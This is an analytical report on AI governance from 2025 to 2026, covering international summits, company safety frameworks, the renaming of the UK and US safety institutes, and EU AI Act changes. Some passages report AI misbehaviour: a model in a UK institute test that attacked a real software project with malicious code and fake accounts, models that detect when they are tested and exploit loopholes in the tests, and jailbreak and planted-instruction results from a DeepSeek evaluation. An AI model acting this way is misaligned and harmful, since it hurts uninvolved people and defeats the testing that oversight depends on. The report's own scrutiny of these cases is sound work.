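The Paris statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, sets out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. The signatories welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use and a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

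The Paris statement mentions safety several times, but mostly in lists of adjectives, such as its call for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". One short paragraph covers the earlier summits. In it, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the role of Bletchley and Seoul, and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk that paragraph specifically commits them to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity".

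The Paris statement does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", and it contains nothing on dangerous capabilities, loss of human control or testing models before release. It also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, the main scientific product of the Bletchley process, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The most significant omission is the shared thresholds that twenty-seven nations had agreed to work on nine months before. The statement neither sets these thresholds nor includes a plan for finishing them.

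The sums announced in Paris were also far larger than the £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research that the British government had announced at Seoul. President Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched an initiative to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The comparison is rough, because most of the Paris money was capital for data centres and other infrastructure from which investors hoped to profit, but it does show that the leaders had come to Paris to talk about investment. In the same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal.

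The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, which was about inclusion and sustainability and contained no new commitment on frontier safety. Many accounts, including Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), wrongly call it a safety declaration, which misrepresents the refusals. The signatories did not revoke any earlier commitments. They praised the Seoul commitments and left the companies to carry them out.

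### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on February 11 that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces his four policy points. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and the preferred choice of other countries. It would oppose excessive regulation, which could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would keep AI free of ideological bias and of censorship by authoritarian governments, and ensure that AI created jobs for American workers. Vance also said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's other discussions.

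*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that his main examples of bad regulation were European laws on online platforms and data privacy, which he said burdened smaller companies with compliance costs. He also warned against relying on cheap technology from authoritarian countries, apparently meaning China, and left before Macron's closing address.

The US government did not formally explain why it refused to sign, as the Law Gazette noted, so Vance's speech is the best available evidence of its reasons. That evidence is imperfect because Vance attacked binding regulation, and the statement contained no binding rules. The administration may have disliked the language on sustainability and inclusion, or the support for AI governance through the United Nations, but Vance did not tie his objections to any passage.

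A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government had not signed the declaration because, although it agreed with much of the text, it felt that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Number 10 also insisted that "this isn't about the US" and that the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*). Five months later, a minister repeated the explanation about governance and security in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit (Twycross, 2025).

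Britain's security objection may have been reasonable even though the Paris statement applied only to civil uses of AI, because a British official could have wanted it to address cyberattacks and biotechnology. Governments had discussed both at Bletchley, although earlier summits had the same limit, according to a note at the head of the statement reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). On that reading, the two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons: Britain thought the text said too little about dangers, while Vance thought governments worried about them too much.

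Some doubted Britain's explanation for its refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. A wish to please Washington is a plausible motive, but the public evidence is inconclusive. The government's emphasis on security fits its decision, days later, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

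### Was the broader agenda a mistake?

The French organisers had a serious case for widening the agenda. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations and found that people around the world wanted access to AI's benefits and a say in how developers design and govern it, rather than to be "passive consumers". The organisers also hoped to move the public discussion from "science fiction to reality". In remarks published by the United Nations, the secretary-general warned the summit of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and said that investment was leaving most developing countries behind.

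The Bletchley Declaration had already mentioned bias, privacy and the digital divide, and the Seoul Declaration's full title included "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". Governments had therefore begun to widen the agenda in 2024, while Biden was still president. In Paris, Macron accepted the need for regulation, telling the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", although he also wanted to cut red tape.

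Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to focus on the risks of advanced AI, its economic effects and the lead of democratic countries. Bengio welcomed the discussions of health and the environment but said that leaders had not taken the risks of frontier models seriously enough, given how soon they might arrive. Amodei had a commercial interest, since his company markets itself on safety and competes with Chinese developers. Bengio also had a stake, having just led the scientific report that the Paris statement left out, but he knew the evidence unusually well.

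The critics have the better argument on the narrow point. Governments could have discussed jobs and energy in Paris and still finished the work on thresholds that they had promised in Seoul, where they had discussed innovation and safety together. By widening the agenda, the French secured a much larger group of signatories, including China and many developing countries. How much that support mattered is less clear, because the signatories committed to so little.

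### Did the companies publish their frameworks?

About ten of the sixteen original signatories met the deadline in some form. According to the ITU, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, judged that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In its press release, The Midas Project (2025) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. It criticised even the better frameworks for vague thresholds.

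METR reached a compatible count in March 2025. It listed twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that signed later, Magic and Nvidia. xAI's policy was still a draft.

In December 2025, METR still counted twelve out of twenty. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The index does not cover the other six.

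The pledge therefore worked fairly well at getting companies to publish safety policies. Only a few companies had such policies before the Seoul summit, and most of the leading American developers have them now. Some important companies are still missing, including Mistral and Z.ai, but these two have been well behind the frontier for most of this period, so their absence is somewhat less dangerous than a refusal by OpenAI or Google would be.

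The Seoul text committed companies not to develop or deploy models if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This was a small improvement on March, when xAI had no conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia had none for halting development.

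Some evidence suggests that the frameworks affected what companies did. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). That is how an if-then commitment should work. But the companies might have added the safeguards anyway to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits, so the safeguards cannot be attributed entirely to the Seoul pledge.

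### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have revised their frameworks often, sometimes narrowing them and sometimes expanding them. In the second version of its framework, from 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, and later versions also cover models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic added cyber operations to the threats it considers. Meta's new framework includes provisions on loss of control and a promise to publish a description of how its models should behave.

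The most serious weakening was of companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided these pledges. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The institute traced Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since.

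The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and three of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, co-wrote the scientists' 2024 plan, so its grades are best read as the judgement of informed critics. The change to the pause pledges is less a matter of judgement, because anyone can compare the companies' public policies with earlier versions.

The Seoul text commits companies not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds. Companies may revise their approach and explain why, but the text has no exception for competition. A framework that lets a company continue because a rival has done so is therefore hard to reconcile with the commitment, unless the company first raises its threshold. The companies' argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the world may lose that developer's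 influence and gain little safety.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would also support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depends on several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. Governments would probably have to negotiate those terms, and at Seoul they had at least started to discuss where the thresholds should lie.

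The frameworks gained legal backing elsewhere. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk levels. A company covered by these rules can no longer drop its framework, though it can still decide much of what goes in it.

### The International AI Safety Report

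The scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley has held up better than the other summit commitments. Bengio's team produced an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the assessment's advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Two shorter updates followed later in 2025, because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up.

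The second full edition came out in February 2026. This time 29 nations and the same three organisations nominated members to its panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The panel's members include China, India, France, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It has not publicly explained why.

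The American withdrawal did little practical damage to the report. More than 100 experts contributed, many of them from American universities, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts. The UK AI Security Institute still helps run the secretariat. The withdrawal did more political damage, because most of the leading developers are American and their government now has no formal part in the one assessment that most other major AI powers support.

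A government that supports the report by nominating a panel member is not necessarily endorsing its findings. The report is meant to give governments a common set of facts. It makes no policy recommendations, and governments are free to ignore its findings.

Bengio's team narrowed the new edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. This brought the report closer to the original subject of Bletchley, which the summits had moved away from. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is one of the report's main findings, and it bears directly on the scientists' recommendations. The report also found that most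 risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

### New Delhi and the next summit

India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and wrote approvingly of capability thresholds and if-then commitments. He also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data, a subject closer to the summit's main themes. Bengio hoped for serious conversations there but did not expect huge announcements, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

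More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom. The text supports secure and trustworthy AI but relies on voluntary initiatives and sets no limits on frontier models. The US administration still opposed international rules, and Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

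Leading developers also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili could help safety by exposing safeguards that work only in English. But the companies did not strengthen the Seoul pledge, and governments did not return to the shared thresholds.

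Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

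## What did the US and UK safety institutes lose and keep when they were renamed?

Testing frontier models was one of the few Bletchley commitments that needed permanent staff, and the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to do it in November 2023. The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The American institute was set up inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and its stated mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Neither institute had its own statute, so neither could block a release or force a company to hand over a model.

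Both institutes depended on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. This came close to the pre-deployment testing that the scientists wanted, although no law required the companies to continue.

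The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, and the American government followed in June. The table compares each institute before it was renamed with how it stood in late 2026.

| | UK before | UK in late 2026 | US before | US in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government body without statutory powers | The same | Part of NIST, without its own statute | The same |
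| Remit | Extreme risks and social harms such as bias | Security, crime and loss of control; no focus on bias | National security, public safety and individual rights | Security testing, voluntary standards, foreign models, opposing foreign regulation |
| Budget | £100 million in initial funding | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | Within the technology department | Within the Cabinet Office, under two directors | Own director, within NIST | Acting director; informal reporting to the White House |
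| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a 17-day interruption | Voluntary agreements with two companies | Voluntary agreements with five companies |
| Published work | Test results and software tools | Test results, software tools and an incident investigation | Joint test results and guidance | Guidance, but no current reports on models' safety |

### What the British government announced

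Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name reflects the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as making images of child abuse with AI. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

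Kyle nevertheless said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he claimed that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

Kyle could fairly argue that bias had never been the institute's main subject, but it had been one of its subjects. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services.

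Kyle told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems (Kyle, 2025). As he described them, none of these programmes would take over testing frontier models for bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

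It was less clear at first what would happen to work on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Meyer thought the institute no longer seemed to focus on this. He had grounds for this view, because the announcement's main examples all involved people misusing AI. Kyle had also told the Munich audience that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

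Kyle corrected that impression in his letter of February 24, telling Parliament that loss of control remained part of the institute's work. He cited the warning in Bengio's International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the government could not ignore them. He may have added this because of the criticism, or the press office may have left it out of an announcement about crime.

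Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. She welcomed the prospect of the UK institute examining the risks of military AI, but warned that unsafe systems could pass superficial checks and be declared safe. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A separate unit negotiated it, but the government was now both testing Anthropic's models and counting on the company for economic growth.

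### Did the British institute's work change?

The UK institute's first grant programme under its new name funded work on loss of control over AI. The government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced up to £200,000 per researcher for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and ensuring oversight and control of highly capable systems.

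Its published research is better evidence. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, analysed a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The testers had left it connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off, and the institute reported no resulting harm. The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently recognised the attack as harmful when asked about it separately.

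This is research on misaligned behaviour, which Meyer feared the institute had dropped. The institute published it even though this harmed its reputation somewhat, because its own test setup had let the model reach a real target.

The cyber work has continued too. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models worked without human help, but the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

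*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests.

Kyle's promise therefore held for the most serious risks from frontier models, which were the main concern of the scientists' plan, but not for bias. The institute still studied some of AI's effects on society. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, for example, covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

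The British institute also kept its resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has attracted top technical staff although companies pay more. Its leadership has changed since the renaming. Adam Beaumont was interim director in December 2025, and by November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

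### Seventeen days without new American models

The British institute had little control over its access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had completed their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners.

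The administration soon reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On October 12 the British government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

Seventeen days can matter a great deal in pre-deployment testing, because a developer may give outside testers only a few weeks before a release. The episode also showed that the companies' goodwill does not guarantee access, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been willing to share their models but the US government asked them not to.

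A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require companies to provide access to their models before selling them in the United Kingdom, but a company could delay its UK release or skip it. If the US government prohibited sharing, the company might face conflicting legal duties. A legal right to access would still be stronger than the present arrangement, under which companies can legally refuse.

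### The missing British law

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised such a law, with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the new government presented its legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms without naming a bill. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence from ministers.

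The government then put the plan off. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers wanted a more comprehensive AI bill that would also deal with copyright. In November 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety, and the institute had no statutory powers. The delay does not count as a rollback, because ministers had promised the law but never formally proposed it. But the lack of a law affects the scientists' recommendations more than the institute's new name does.

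In *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable. But they pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

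The committee identified ten gaps in British policy, and most match something Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for. They include the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting, powers to halt deployment, adequate liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. The MPs recommended giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm. Ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations, although it is a cross-party group with a Labour chair.

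The government has so far chosen a narrower route. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, which cover the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These protections could include ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The announcement also named the risk that autonomous systems might evade human oversight. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The new protections could give the United Kingdom its first rules on reporting AI incidents, but they would not by themselves give the institute a right to test models.

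Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI evaluators by supplying the software and helping to define what an evaluator must be able to do. The national accreditation body could then certify firms that met the requirements. More people could then check models, but this would not help with a model that its developer refused to share. The institute would also have an interest in the commercial success of the firms whose standards it was setting, so ministers would need to keep its work on standards separate from its support for the industry.

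### What Lutnick changed in the United States

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and he promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

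This description was misleading because the institute had no power to regulate, and its guidance and agreements were voluntary. Lutnick kept most of its practical work. CAISI would stay within NIST, reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

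That phrase could still exclude risks such as loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's ability to find software flaws. Lutnick mentioned neither loss of control nor the individual rights that had been part of the old mission. His list did not prohibit work on either subject, and the AI Action Plan recommended research on control the following month.

Lutnick also gave CAISI new tasks that had more to do with competition. It would assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and look for hidden vulnerabilities or foreign influence in them. It would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

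These tasks fit poorly with independent testing. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign government could use the finding to justify the kind of regulation that CAISI is supposed to oppose. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The problem is milder at CAISI, which does not regulate anyone, but its reports are useful only if readers trust it to publish unwelcome results.

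CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models shows how the two purposes can mix. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

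These safety findings are useful to any company choosing a model. But CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. That comparison helps American companies sell their models but has nothing to do with safety. The evaluation would have been a better test of CAISI's independence if CAISI had examined American models as critically as DeepSeek's, instead of using them mainly as a baseline.

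The US institute, now called CAISI, kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in revised form. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they were renegotiated to align with Lutnick's directives, and that CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by June 2026. CAISI therefore has access to more companies than it did before the renaming.

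### New instructions for outside researchers

The change in priorities was easier to see in NIST's relations with outside researchers. In 2024 NIST had founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which companies, universities and other organisations would contribute to measurement standards for AI safety. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised cooperation agreement, removing references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and instead asking them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Lutnick announced the institute's new name three months later.

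NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on May 29, 2026. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had published no records of its meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much work the change interrupted. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening.

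The new programme has a broader purpose but continues some of the old safety agenda, particularly where it is useful for national security. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* adds investment and "economically beneficial adoption" to the consortium's concerns and lists six task groups. Most of the groups work on ways to test, measure and document AI systems. One of the six is a restarted group on chemical and biological security, and another will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in models that intelligence analysts might use.

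Members also face strict limits on what they may say. The amended agreement gives them a fixed statement about their participation and forbids further public statements about the consortium. NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for review before publication. The FAQ's rules go well beyond the reasonable aim of stopping companies from advertising membership as an endorsement, and they could discourage a university researcher from criticising the consortium's work.

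### How CAISI lost its leaders and stopped reporting on models

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025. News outlets also reported planned cuts among NIST's recently hired employees, who included much of the young institute's staff, but it is unclear how many of them lost their jobs.

CAISI's leadership remained unstable in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

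Control was meanwhile moving towards the White House. In the spring of 2026, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

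Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both are possible. The British institute has also moved closer to the head of government and is no less willing to publish awkward findings, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Without those reports, outsiders cannot tell whether political pressure is affecting the results.

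CAISI still publishes some guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on its draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. It has also issued recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Companies can use this guidance to test their models, but it doesn't include the results of the government's own tests.

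CAISI's list of tasks has grown, but it still receives $10 million a year, as it did in 2024. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would give CAISI firmer protection.

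In the autumn the administration renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the body's main role in the same words Lutnick used in 2025, except that "commercial AI systems" has become "commercial SI systems".

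### What happened to the international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. At its founding in November 2024, its members wrote that they aimed to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

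The network's new name describes a narrower, more technical purpose. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only in the network's former name and emphasizes measurement, public trust and adoption. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator. All ten founding members remained, including the United States, and the Canadian and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their own names.

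The network's members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises independent evaluators on how to choose suitable tests, keep records and make results comparable. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and settings to find a model's best performance. A tester who tries only one simple prompt may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

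These common methods could help governments trust one another's tests, as the scientists at the Venice dialogue had wanted. But the guidance does not set a threshold for when a bad result should delay a release, and the network has no power to enforce one. The network's less political name may have helped keep the Trump administration involved, though the network's members have not given that as a reason for the new name.

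### A change of label or a change of priorities?

Early reactions to CAISI's renaming were divided. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role appeared to be "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the change a continuation of the core mission (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). But Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

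The American centre kept its testing agreements and the same budget, and it focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks, all of which supports Carson's view. Its task of opposing foreign regulation, the price comparison in its DeepSeek evaluation and the instructions to outside researchers support Carvao's. On balance, Carvao was closer to the truth about the centre's purpose, and Carson about its daily work in 2025. The vacant directorship and missing reports are weaker evidence for either view, because these problems arose about a year later and could just as easily be the result of disorganisation as of a deliberate choice.

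The British institute is easier to judge because it has published so much. Its clearest loss was its work on bias. Its 2026 work on misaligned behaviour would have fitted under the old name. Some of the change in language was probably meant to please Washington, as Meyer suspected when he said Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump's strategy. If so, it did not protect the institute from the White House's request in September 2026.

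## What did the EU's simplification push drop, delay and leave in place?

Unlike the American and British institutes, the EU's regulator can legally demand access to a model, and only another EU law could take that power away. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in June 2026, was the first law to amend the AI Act. It postponed a large part of the Act, the part least related to what the scientists recommended.

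### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act has two main sets of rules, which people debating the delay often confuse. One set covers "high-risk" uses of AI. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers must manage the software's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the system. Annex III of the Act lists these stand-alone uses. The same rules apply to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts, if those products need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws.

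These rules depend on a system's purpose, so a small model that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk, while a frontier model that people use only to draft emails does not.

The other set covers general-purpose AI models, whatever people do with them. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their hardware adequate cybersecurity. These duties started a year before most of the Act. Radel-Cormann (2025) explains in *Early application of the AI Act* that they started early because the technology was advancing and spreading so quickly.

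Only the rules for models closely match the scientists' plan, which mostly started from what a model is capable of.

### The end of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission first moved to drop a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which it had introduced in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation in national courts. On February 11, 2025, it adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw.

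A person who sues for compensation usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused them damage. Causation is hard to prove when the harm came from a system whose workings only the developer can examine. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if it refused. If the claimant had shown a fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that it did. The company could have rebutted either presumption.

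Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rates someone as a bad risk, and the person suspects that the developer trained it on faulty data. Under ordinary rules, the person has to find out how the developer trained the system and then show that the faulty data changed the score. Under the directive, the person could have asked the court for the training records. If the person used them to show a breach of the AI Act's data rules, the developer would have had to show that the breach did not affect the score. The person would still have had to prove the loss.

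The directive would have helped victims of frontier models less. Its right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems. For other AI, courts would have presumed a causal link only if they found it excessively difficult to prove. The directive would have made some claims easier to win, but not created the liability for foreseeable harm that the scientists wanted.

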